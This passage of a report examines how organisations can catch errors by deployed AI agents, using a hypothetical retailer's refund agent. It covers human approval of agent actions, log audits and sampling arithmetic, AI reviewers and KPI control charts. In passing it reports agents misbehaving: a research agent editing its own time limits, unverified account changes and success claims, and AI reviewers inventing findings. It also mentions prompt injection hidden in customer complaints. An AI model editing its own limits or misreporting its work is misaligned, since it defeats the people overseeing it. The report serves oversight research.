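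Anthropic published these results when it made the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Each saw only one planted command, so the decline from 17% to 5% compares different people, and people who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Still, the overall refusal rate is so low that if people refused twice as many dangerous commands in their own projects, they would still approve nearly three-quarters.

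Some requests also give the approver too little information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it named a setup script without showing what the script would do. A request to refund €18 for a broken mug is easier to understand than a shell command, but it still doesn't show whether the customer has already had a refund for that mug.

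#### Errors that survive a real check

Some misses have causes other than habit. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete short Python programming tasks with an agent and hand over the code once they were satisfied with it. Some of the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning one that passed the automatic checks provided. Participants knew those checks covered only basic functions. They resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects.

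Participants did at least one check of their own in 65 of the 71 cases, but many of these checks could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code added up a member's charges but ignored refunds, which it should have subtracted. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants produced evidence that revealed the defect in 35 cases, recognised what it meant in 30 and fixed the code in 26. They resolved two more defects in other ways.

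Participants were often confident in work that was wrong. In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. An organisation would therefore learn little by asking approvers whether they were certain.

The retailer's errors are more like these defects than like a command to delete a database, because a mistaken refund looks plausible. Suppose all 25 faults in a week were wrong refunds and an employee had to approve each one. The employee would stop about three at the rate of Anthropic's testers, or about ten at the programmers' rate. The true number could lie outside that range, because comparing a refund with a policy is a different task from what either group did.

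People do worse still when an attacker has compromised the agent. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 participants work with agents on realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or managing email, after attackers had corrupted what the agent read, remembered or did. Only 8.6% perceived an attack and 2.7% identified it correctly, although 75.3% had felt confident about recognising AI risks. In some scenarios, technical experts were more susceptible than others because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to the content. Participants judged the agent's help with a whole task, so the figures are limited evidence of how well people judge single permission requests. They do suggest that a supervisor is a weak defence against a customer who hides instructions for the agent in a complaint.

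### What users of current agents do

In ordinary use, people approve almost every request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and the company's figure from August 2026 was 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. The rise might mean that users pay less attention, the agent makes fewer bad requests, or different people now use it.

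Users' settings are more informative. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Many users evidently decided the prompts were not worth answering.

People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of the agent's turns (stretches of work between starting and stopping) among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping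 in when needed.

People often interrupt agents for reasons other than catching an error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from people who already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. The data do not include errors that nobody noticed, so they can't be used to estimate what share people catch. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so fatigue from long watching probably matters little in most turns, but some now exceed 45 minutes.

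Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, of whom 57% watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reason for intervening, which 65% gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

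In the same survey, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among people who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more without close review.

Developers who knew about the dangers were not more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many incidents they heard of and how readily they approved actions. The survey relies on self-reports from a sample that does not represent all developers.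 Even so, it gives managers little reason to expect that warning people about risks will be enough to make them review actions closely.

Only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did, so people who approve without looking may not be relying on a later review to catch what they miss.

### When real-time supervision works

Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. Control includes the ability to stay focused, which is hard when the work is dull enough that a normal person's attention drifts. An employee who can block a refund but cannot open the order record lacks knowledge. One who has to clear sixty refunds an hour may have power and knowledge but no time to use them.

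Human supervisors sometimes catch automation's errors, but Sterz and colleagues describe the research as mixed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite several web agents that performed better with a person steering them than alone. They also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone.

Programmers with more expertise resolved more silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that supervisors need to know the work more than the tool.

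Time probably matters as well. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the difference must be time spent fixing the code after finding the problem. But a supervisor who has ten seconds for each refund cannot make the kind of check that exposed these defects.

Feedback may help people choose what to check. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they resolved then rose from 28% to 51%. More of their checks in the second round addressed what could be wrong, though they didn't check more often. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice could account for some of the gain.

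An obvious failure also makes people more alert, perhaps only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases involved only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds, people supervising an agent that is nearly always right will see few failures that would keep them alert.

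Warnings can provide some of those reminders. Li and colleagues conclude that a warning works best if it interrupts the person and they can easily verify the problem. For the retailer, this might mean pausing a refund and showing the approver that the order has already been refunded. A better display is less certain to help. The final design by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped 12 participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

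In ordinary use, Claude Code users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the agent's plans. Plans come up less often than permission requests, are better explained and determine much of what follows. Some of the plan rejections must be matters of taste, since a user can dislike a plan that contains no error, but the rejections still show that people do not approve everything a machine proposes.

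Developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues who inspected line-by-line changes to code were also less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, even though its automated check did much better than the testers. The check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and some of those 52 were in the test set because an employee had refused them. The company's engineers concede that switching to the automated check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action before approving it.

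### From the laboratory to daily work

No study has established how these detection rates carry over to everyday work, and there are reasons to expect both higher and lower rates there. People usually miss a larger share of the targets they are searching for when those targets are rare, and errors are far rarer in everyday work than in experiments. Two-thirds of the main tasks set by Dissanayake and colleagues started with defective code, whereas the retailer's supervisor would see one faulty conversation in a hundred.

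On the other hand, employees know their own products and may be held responsible for a loss. One of the programmers said that the tasks had felt low-stakes and that they would have checked more if the work had been serious. An experimental session is also too short to show whether months of supervision build judgment or entrench the habit of approving.

The nearest thing to evidence from daily work comes from real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged for review in May and June 2026. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This agrees with the company's experiment, but users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. An AI model graded the harm, and the percentages do not measure how common it was in unflagged sessions.

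The headline rates also leave out false alarms. A supervisor who refused every refund would catch every wrong one but also block every correct one. To judge whether supervision helps, an organisation needs to know how often people stop correct actions as well as how often they miss bad ones, and the planted-command study reported only the misses.

Most of the measurements concern software developers, who usually supervise an agent that is doing their own work and want it to finish. A retailer's supervisor would have a narrower task, clearer rules and less reason to rush the agent, but many more cases. These experiments also do not compare real-time approval with retrospective audit on the same errors. A refund that looks right to an approver may look just as right to an auditor who reads the trace later, so poor real-time detection does not by itself show that an audit would find more.

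The retailer could measure how well its own supervisors catch errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends "canaries", known errors that an organisation plants in an agent's output to see whether people catch them. Over several weeks, the retailer could add invented faulty refunds to the approval queue, with safeguards so that none are paid out. It could then count how many of these its employees stop and how many genuine refunds they wrongly block.

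## What can a review of logs find, and how many must be read?

An auditor can spend longer on each case than an employee who approves refunds in a queue, but reads far fewer cases. Someone who reads 300 conversations chosen at random has about a 95% chance of coming across a fault that affects one conversation in a hundred, and about a 26% chance if it affects one in a thousand. These figures hold only if the log is complete and the reader recognises every fault. Many logs are incomplete and reviewers often disagree, so the true chances are lower.

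### What the log has to contain

To reconstruct one case, a reviewer at the retailer needs five things:

- **Inputs.** These are the customer's messages and everything else the agent read, as they stood at that moment.
- **Tool calls and their results.** The reviewer needs the exact request that the agent sent to the payment system and the exact reply, including any error message.
- **Versions.** If the vendor replaced the model on Tuesday, the reviewer has to be able to separate Monday's traces from Wednesday's. The same goes for the agent's instructions.
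- **Permissions.** A €60 refund means that the cap failed if the limit was €50 that day, but it may be in order if a manager had raised the limit.
- **Effects on outside systems.** The payment provider's records show whether the money moved. The agent's message to the customer shows only that the agent reported a refund.

The last item is easy to overlook because a transcript can look complete without it. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes an airline agent that cancelled two duplicate bookings and told the customer so without looking up the reservations again. Both cancellations had gone through, but tool calls can fail without an error message, and the conversation might have looked much the same if these had failed.

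Permissions are among the items most often missing from logs. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies, 16 of them on how to record what agents do. Most of the 16 record operational details such as inputs, results and timings. Fewer record permissions or reasoning, because software can observe a tool call directly but stores the authorisation behind it only if a developer arranges this. Records of exchanges between agents are also patchy. The systems studied are mostly research systems, so commercial products may keep better or worse logs.

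Logs from two vendors can also use the same words for different things. Wang and colleagues warn that converting records to a common format does not remove these differences in meaning. "Refund succeeded" might mean that the payment provider accepted the request in one system and that the customer received the money in another.

### The agent's own explanation

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that benchmarks show what an agent achieved, while only logs reveal how and why. A good log does show how, but the reasons are harder to establish because the only direct statement of them is usually text the model wrote, before it acted or when someone asked afterwards. A language model can produce a plausible reason whether or not that reason led to the action.

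Better-written explanations do not solve this. According to Passi and Singh, a coherent explanation may still fail to help a reviewer, and explanations get longer as the work gets more complex. When a log contains no reasoning, some software reconstructs the agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs. Wang and colleagues point out that this inference is less direct evidence than the record itself.

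Reviewers can still use an agent's explanation as a lead. If the agent wrote that it refunded €18 because the mug was under guarantee, the reviewer can check whether it opened the guarantee record before paying. If it didn't, the log does not support the stated reason, even if the refund was justified.

Rerunning the case is a stronger test of what caused an error. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets developers return a team of agents to an earlier point, edit one message and see what changes. The retailer could remove the suspect policy sentence in a test copy of its system and rerun the case there. It would need several reruns, because a language model may behave differently each time even if nothing has been edited.

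### Missing and altered records

A reviewer cannot find what the software never recorded, even by reading a larger sample of the log. Most logging code sits inside the agent's own software, where it captures plenty of context but misses actions that bypass it. Other tools record traffic at a boundary, such as a gateway between the agent and the payment system. They catch actions taken by more routes, but their records make it harder to tell which task an action belonged to. Wang and colleagues found that only a few methods combine the two approaches.

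As a simple check, the retailer can compare the payment provider's list of refunds with the agent's log each week. If a refund is on the provider's list but not in the log, something is issuing refunds without logging them, perhaps an old integration or a test script that nobody switched off.

Logs also need protection from the agent. Passi and Singh recount how a research agent from Sakana AI ran into time limits on its experiments and tried to edit the code to extend the limits instead of making the experiments faster. That agent did not touch a log, but an agent that can edit its own limits could, given access, also delete an error message that blocks its task. People, such as a manager who answers for the complaint figures or a vendor who faces a claim, can also have motives to alter logs.

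The usual precaution is to store the log where the agent and the staff who run it can add entries but cannot change or delete them. Engineers can also link the entries by having the software compute a short digital fingerprint of each one and include it in the next, so that a later edit breaks the chain. Someone who controls the entire log could recompute every fingerprint after an edit, so a second person or an outside service has to keep a recent copy. An intact chain shows only that nobody changed the entries after the software wrote them, and they may have been wrong or incomplete from the start.

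When a retailer buys its agent, the vendor may hold the most useful records. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations adopt an agent only if they are guaranteed clear retention periods, independent assessment and access to logs after an incident.

Customer logs also contain personal data, which the retailer may want to remove before anyone reads them. But deleting every name and address could hide the fault. If the agent sent one customer's address to another, the reviewer would see only blanks and miss the error. Replacing each customer's details with a consistent code avoids this, because the reviewer can still see that customer A's address appeared in a reply to customer B.

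### How long one case can take

Epperson and colleagues asked a team of five AI agents which two of the US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents planned, searched the web, wrote code and exchanged 90 messages before they answered. The log was 7,230 words long. Passi and Singh use the example to show that complete records can still be very hard to audit.

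The agents' answer was wrong (the correct one is Braintree and Honolulu). Anyone who knew the right answer could have seen this in seconds, but finding out where the agents went wrong meant reading the log, which takes about half an hour at an ordinary reading speed. A second question, about baseball statistics, produced 71 messages totalling 6,368 words and another wrong answer. Five Microsoft developers told the researchers that they usually saved all the messages in one text file and read it afterwards, which they found cumbersome.

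A conversation about a broken mug is much shorter. If each of the retailer's traces takes three minutes to read, 300 of them take 15 hours. At half an hour each, they would take 150 hours, nearly a month of full-time work. *AgentRx* (2026) notes that diagnosing a failed run also takes domain expertise, including knowledge of the agent's tools and the policies it should follow.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests reading some traces in full and, for others, only the beginning and end or a few turns on either side of an event of interest. The reviewer can then cover more traces in the same time but will recognise a smaller share of the faults, and that share matters as much as the number of traces.

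### The chance of finding a fault

Let *p* be the fault rate, *s* the share of faults that a reviewer recognises and *n* the number of traces in a random sample. Each trace leads to a discovery with probability *ps*, because it has to contain the fault and the reviewer has to notice it. The chance that one trace leads to nothing is 1 − *ps*, and the chance that all *n* lead to nothing is (1 − *ps*)^*n*. The chance of at least one discovery is therefore

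1 − (1 − *ps*)^*n*.

| Fault rate | Share recognised | 75 traces | 300 traces | 1,000 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 53% | 95% | over 99% |
| 1% | 70% | 41% | 88% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 7% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 70% | 5% | 19% | 50% |

The formula depends on *p* and *s* only through their product, so a reviewer who recognises half the faults has to read twice as many traces for the same chance as one who recognises them all. A 95% chance takes about 3 divided by *ps* traces. For a reviewer who recognises every fault, that is 300 traces for a 1% fault and 3,000 for a 0.1% fault, which is more than the 2,500 conversations the retailer's agent handles in a week.

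The size of the pool hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it. If the 300 traces come from a single week's 2,500, the chance of finding a 1% fault is 96% instead of 95%. But the sample has to be random, because a reviewer who takes the last 300 traces on Friday afternoon will miss a fault that occurs only on Monday mornings. *p* is the rate over the whole period that the sample covers, so a 1% fault that began halfway through the week counts as 0.5% in that week's sample.

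#### When the sample is clean

If a reviewer finds no faults in 300 randomly chosen traces, the agent may still have faults, but the reviewer can be 95% confident that they occur in fewer than about 1% of cases. This is an example of the statistical rule of three: if *n* random cases contain no fault, the fault rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The rule follows from the formula above. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no faults in 300 traces would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%, and a higher rate would make that chance smaller.

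A rate just below 1% would still mean almost 100 faulty conversations every four weeks. The rule also holds only if reviewers miss nothing. If they recognise 70% of faults, the upper limit from the same clean sample rises to about 1.4%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require 3,000 clean traces, even with reviewers who miss nothing.

If the reviewer finds three faults in 300, the best estimate of the fault rate is 1%, but anything from about 0.2% to 2.9% is compatible with the result. A rise from three faults one month to five the next is therefore only weak evidence that the rate has changed.

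### Random and targeted samples

Selecting traces by their features can greatly reduce how many must be read. Suppose the retailer selects the 5% of conversations in which the refund was close to the cap or the customer wrote again within two days, and these contain half of all the faults. If 1% of all conversations have a fault, then 10% of the selected ones do, and reading 30 of them gives the same 95% chance of finding a fault as reading 300 chosen at random.

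Dubois and colleagues also suggest selecting runs that hit an error or a limit, cases that barely passed or failed, and successes that took suspiciously few steps, which may mean the agent found a shortcut. They advise reading more of any rare category that matters. If 5% of a chatbot's conversations involve a mental health crisis, a purely random sample would contain too few to judge how it responds.

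But people can only target faults they have thought of. Suppose the agent starts giving wrong advice about guarantees and customers believe it. No refund is close to the cap and nobody writes back, so the targeted sample will contain few or none of these conversations, however many the retailer reads. A random sample is equally likely to include any conversation, so it can turn up a kind of fault that nobody expected. It can also show how many faults the targeted selection misses.

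The retailer could read, for instance, 200 traces chosen at random and 100 chosen because they looked suspicious, and keep the two sets of results separate. If it pooled them and reported 12 faults in 300, the fault rate would appear to be 4%, even though most of the 12 might have come from the suspicious traces.

Reviewers' own preferences are a poor basis for choosing which logs to read. In the tutor study by Faas and colleagues, most tutors liked the new filter because it helped them find the conversations that interested them most. This made the work less dull, but interesting conversations are not a random sample and are not necessarily the risky ones.

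### Detection delay

A fault that affects 1% of the retailer's conversations spoils 25 a week. It can begin at any time between two audits, so on average it runs for half the interval before the next one. Even if that next audit finds it, the fault will have spoiled an average of 50 conversations if audits are every four weeks, or 12 to 13 if they are weekly.

An audit that reads only a sample may not find it at once. If the retailer reads 300 of the month's 10,000 conversations, or 3%, then on average about 33 faulty conversations take place before one of them lands in the sample. This number is the same for common and rare faults, although 33 cases of a rare fault take longer to build up. Adding it to the wait for the next audit gives the average damage:

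| Reading plan | Spoiled while waiting for an audit | Spoiled before a faulty case enters the sample | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 traces once a month | 50 | 33 | 83 |
| 75 traces every week | 12–13 | 33 | 46 |
| 300 traces every week | 12–13 | 8 | 21 |

The first two plans take the same number of hours, so the retailer can nearly halve the damage just by spreading its reading over the month. Reading 11 traces a day would lower the total further, to about 35, but no schedule gets below 33 unless the retailer reads more traces or selects them better. If reviewers recognise only 70% of the faults, that minimum rises to 48.

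These figures are averages and cover only the period before the fault is discovered. The fault keeps spoiling conversations until someone corrects the agent. A retailer that audits every week but changes the agent's instructions once a quarter gains little from the weekly audit unless it can switch off the affected function in the meantime. Some faults cause harm too severe to allow any such delay.

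### Eight tutors over three months

Someone also has to do this reading week after week, and the best evidence on what that is like comes from Faas and colleagues' study of statistics tutors. The researchers sat in on twelve weekly meetings, held workshops after six and twelve weeks, and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

The learning assistant had 2,493 interactions with students over the three months. If the eight tutors each read the required minimum of five conversations a week, together they would have read 480 over twelve weeks. That is about a fifth of the total, compared with the retailer's 3%, assuming each interaction was a separate conversation and no two tutors read the same one.

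The tutors found the amount of work manageable and liked being free to decide how to do it, but in both workshops they described its content as repetitive. Individual tutors called it boring, tedious and "like a chore". One said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", since a tutor's job was to help students. The tutors brought the task up less and less in the weekly meetings as the term went on.

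The researchers updated the assistant only once based on the tutors' comments, in week nine. They revised its instructions so that it gave shorter explanations and hints that revealed less of the answer. The new software also let tutors receive comments on their feedback and write to students directly. After this, all but one tutor reported a greater sense of mastery in the questionnaires, although they still doubted that their work had much effect. At least one tutor used the messages to students to correct the assistant's individual errors.

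The tutors also lacked a common standard. One noticed that he had objected to something in one conversation and to its opposite in another. Several asked for guidance so that they would all judge the same way. Faas and colleagues argue that better software cannot provide this standard, because someone with authority first has to decide how the assistant should behave. Until then, each reviewer decides alone. This leaves *s* in the formula without a clear meaning, because reviewers who disagree about what counts as a fault cannot count how many they missed.

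The tutors had only about three weeks with the new software, and the study did not measure how many of the assistant's errors they caught. But bored reviewers who doubt that their work matters are likely to read less carefully. Log reading is dull because it is repetitive, and live displays are also dull to watch, since hardly anything happens. The tutors suggested practical remedies, such as grouping similar conversations so that they could comment once on all of them. The retailer could also rotate the Friday reading among several employees and tell them each week what it had changed because of their findings.

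### How far reviewers agree

Two reviewers can agree on most traces and still find different faults. If two employees read the same 100 traces and each flags a different five, they still agree on the other 90. Researchers therefore report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and slightly below zero for these two employees.

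In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people separately labelled the errors in 60 failed agent runs, using 17 categories. They agreed on 86.8% of the labels, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.47. The two figures imply that they would have agreed about three-quarters of the time by chance, because most errors are absent from most runs.

Other studies report much higher agreement. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), which covers 1,794 runs by coding agents with more than 63,000 steps, kappa between two human reviewers ranged from 0.78 to 0.94. An AI model first drafted the labels, with evidence, because purely manual labelling would have cost too much. Both reviewers then checked the complete run and decided on the labels. Starting from the same draft could have drawn them towards the same answer, so the high agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Dubois and colleagues recommend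 that people who label traces to test an AI reviewer should not see its output first.

Training and discussion help people agree. In early trials for *How2Everything* (2026), which studied written instructions rather than agent logs, some annotators flagged every departure from a reference text, while others missed indisputable failures because the text read smoothly. Agreement was poor, at 0.27 on a scale similar to kappa, so the researchers revised the training and added examples. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which analysed language model errors, two annotators agreed on 71.4% of one set of 21 cases before discussing their categories. After the discussion, their overall agreement on that kind of judgment was 88.2%.

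An agent's fluent replies could mislead the retailer's reviewers in the same way as those smooth instructions. To check, the retailer could have two employees independently read the same 30 traces each month, discuss every difference and write the outcome into the standard. Even if they agreed, both could have missed the same fault. The retailer could estimate *s* directly by planting errors, which it could also use to test its approvers.

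### AI-assisted log review

An AI model can read every trace, so no sampling is needed, but it may still fail to recognize a problem in what it reads. Sharma and colleagues built AgentPex, which extracts rules from an agent's instructions and has a language model check each trace against them. They tested it on 424 simulated customer-service conversations in telecoms, retail and airlines. Checking one trace cost about 1.9 US cents. At that price, the retailer could check all 2,500 of its weekly conversations for less than $50.

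The tool found many breaches that the results alone did not show. In 48 of 58 conversations where one of the tested models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, achieved a perfect result, it broke at least one rule of procedure. Most of that model's breaches were trivial, such as writing to the customer in the same message as a tool call. But some breaches were serious. Another model, o4-mini, changed customers' accounts seven times without first verifying the customer's identity. These are old models, so current agents may break rules less often.

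AgentPex was much worse at finding wrong results. At one threshold, one of its checks flagged 48% of failed conversations. When a failed and a successful conversation are picked at random, that check gives the failed one the worse score 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Sharma and colleagues explain that some errors, particularly wrong database entries, do not reliably show up in the conversation. This is another reason to log the effects on outside systems.

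False alarms also matter when faults are rare. Suppose an AI reviewer caught 48% of the retailer's 25 faulty conversations in a week and wrongly flagged 5% of the other 2,475 (the 5% is an assumption). It would flag about 136 conversations for human review, of which 12 were faulty. The flagged conversations would still be about nine times as likely to be faulty as randomly chosen ones, so the AI reviewer would be a good way to choose a targeted sample. The other 13 faulty conversations would be among those it passed, and the retailer would learn of them only if people read some of those too. Dubois and colleagues also advise having people read some unflagged cases when an automated check reports only what it has flagged.

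In several studies, AI reviewers agree with people about as well as people agree with each other:

- In *AlphaDiana*, the AI's labels matched the human ones 88.0% of the time, against 86.8% between the two people.
- In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts reviewed 25 traces. They agreed with one another 92.6% of the time and with the AI 95.7% of the time.
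- *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) reports kappas of 0.72 and 0.81 between a person and an AI model that named the type of failure.

Two AI reviewers do not always agree, however. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.82 between two models that labelled the same traces. In *BenchTrace* (2026), two other models identified types of failure in six tasks, and kappa ranged from 0.23 to 0.64. An AI reviewer that does well on one company's traces may therefore do badly on another's, so the retailer would have to test it on its own traces.

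Dubois and colleagues suspected that AI models were refusing some of a set of cybersecurity tasks, so they first searched the logs for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous". The search found a few refusals but missed others that were phrased differently. They then wrote instructions for an AI reviewer, defining four categories from no refusal to complete refusal, tested the reviewer on ten traces and revised the instructions. At first, the reviewer sometimes continued the task in the trace instead of grading the trace.

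They recommend asking an AI reviewer to cite the passage that supports each finding, because these models sometimes report things that are not in the trace. They also warn that a model may favour its own output or that of similar models, so the retailer would do better to use a different model from the one that runs its agent. A customer who hides instructions in a complaint might also influence the AI that later reads the log. When the vendor releases a new version of the reviewing model, people have to check it against human labels again before they rely on it.

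## What do periodic KPI reviews show and miss?

Managers who review an agent's key performance indicators (KPIs) can see large changes in its work, but they usually miss faults that are rare, affect a small group or aren't reported by customers. A KPI is a figure that an organisation tracks over time, such as the complaint rate. The retailer's software can calculate a KPI from all 2,500 of the week's conversations at almost no cost, whereas an employee can read only a few hundred traces. Managers can also compare periods and notice that complaints have doubled since spring, which nobody could learn from a single trace. But each conversation adds only a number or a yes or no to the total, so the KPI doesn't show what happened in any one conversation.

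### Activity, outcomes and harm

Activity KPIs count what the agent does, outcome KPIs count what customers get from it, and harm KPIs count what goes wrong.

| KPI for the retail agent | Type | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations closed | Activity | The agent may close a conversation without solving the problem |
| Problems solved at first contact | Outcome | A customer who gives up looks the same as one who is satisfied |
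| Refunds reversed | Harm | The figure includes only the wrong refunds that someone found |
| Complaints | Harm | Customers who gain from an error, or never notice it, don't complain |

If the Friday reviewer gets better at spotting wrong refunds, employees will reverse more of them and the agent will appear to have got worse. If reversals fall to zero, the agent may have stopped making mistakes, or nobody may be checking for them.

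Activity can rise because the service got worse. If 300 customers a week have to write twice because the first answer was wrong, the agent closes 300 more conversations a week.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that AI coding tools increased software developers' activity much more than their results. They used data on more than 100,000 developers to compare those who adopted the tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Using all the tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by only 30%. Developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code.

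Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and launching products. They found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release did not increase. They could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and their data leave out software that companies build for internal use. Some of the extra code may therefore have gone into better releases. Even so, a manager counting commits would have concluded that output had almost tripled.

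### How a control chart works

Every KPI varies by chance. If 2% of the retailer's conversations normally lead to a complaint, it can expect about 50 complaints a week, but 44 or 57 would be unremarkable. A control chart plots the weekly figure between two limits, and a result outside them suggests that something has changed. The formula in University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* places the limits at

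*p* ± 3√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the usual rate and *n* the number of cases. For *p* = 0.02 and *n* = 2,500, the square root is 0.0028, which is one standard deviation. Three of these are 0.84 percentage points, so the limits are 1.16% and 2.84%, or 29 and 71 complaints.

The limits are set at three standard deviations because 99.7% of sample proportions fall within that distance of the mean, according to a statistics textbook from eCampusOntario. With the retailer's numbers, an unchanged agent would exceed the upper limit about once in ten years if complaints were independent of one another. But if a lorry breaks down and 40 parcels arrive late, complaints may exceed the limit even though the agent has done nothing wrong.

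Now suppose that a fault affects 1% of conversations, or 25 a week, and leads one in ten affected customers to complain. This adds an average of 2.5 complaints a week and raises the complaint rate from 2% to 2.1%. The chance of exceeding the limit in any one week is about 0.6%, so a signal would take more than three years on average, by which time the fault would have affected over 4,000 conversations.

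The result depends heavily on how many affected customers complain. If all 25 did, the complaint rate would be 3% and the chart would probably signal within two weeks. If only one in ten does, the fault has to affect about 210 conversations a week, or 8.4%, before the chart has an even chance of signalling in a given week. If the fault is giving customers refunds they aren't owed, hardly anyone will complain.

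#### Small changes that last

Other charts are better at detecting small, lasting changes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which adds up deviations from the usual level. Each week, the retailer would subtract the usual 50 and a small allowance for chance from the number of complaints, then add the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero. After a few bad weeks, normal weeks would bring the total back down, but a lasting increase would eventually push it over a threshold.

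If the retailer tuned a CUSUM to this fault and accepted one false alarm every ten years, it would detect the fault after roughly 40 weeks. If it accepted one every two years, it would need about 20 weeks. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off between false alarms and delay in monitoring deployed models. But even in 20 weeks there would be about 500 faulty conversations, whereas someone who read 75 random traces a week and recognised the fault would find it after about 46 faulty conversations on average.

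The retailer also has to decide what counts as usual. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes limits fixed during an initial period from limits that move with recent results, which suit systems that naturally drift. Fixed limits may produce false alarms in December, when customers order different things. Moving limits have a worse drawback for an audit, because a fault that has lasted two months becomes part of the baseline. It would be safer to keep the limits fixed and reset them only after someone has read enough cases to explain the new level.

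### Harm hidden in an average

A fault can be severe for a small group and barely affect the average. Suppose the agent normally solves 80% of problems at first contact, and an update damages its handling of Turkish, the language of 100 conversations a week. Its success rate in Turkish falls to 50%, but the overall rate falls only to 78.8%, which is still above the lower control limit of 77.6%. A separate chart for Turkish would have a lower limit of 68%, so the retailer would almost certainly notice the problem in the first week.

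Agents perform differently across languages. *BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the same tasks in 23 languages. All five succeeded less often in languages with few resources for AI development, such as Tamil, Khmer and Belarusian, than in widely supported ones such as English and Spanish. The gap ranged from 5.7 to 9.5 percentage points.

Poor translation of the test tasks may explain part of that. On a similar benchmark, *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) attributes 55% of the gap between languages to real agent failures, 35% to translation defects and 10% to scoring errors.

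The gap also depends on which parts of the system are in the other language. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models on customer-service tasks for shops, airlines and telecoms companies. The average success rate was 62% in English, 61% when only the conversation was in another language, and 51% when the policies, tool descriptions and database were in that language too. A retailer that keeps its policies in English might therefore see little difference between customers, but it can't know without separating the figures by language.

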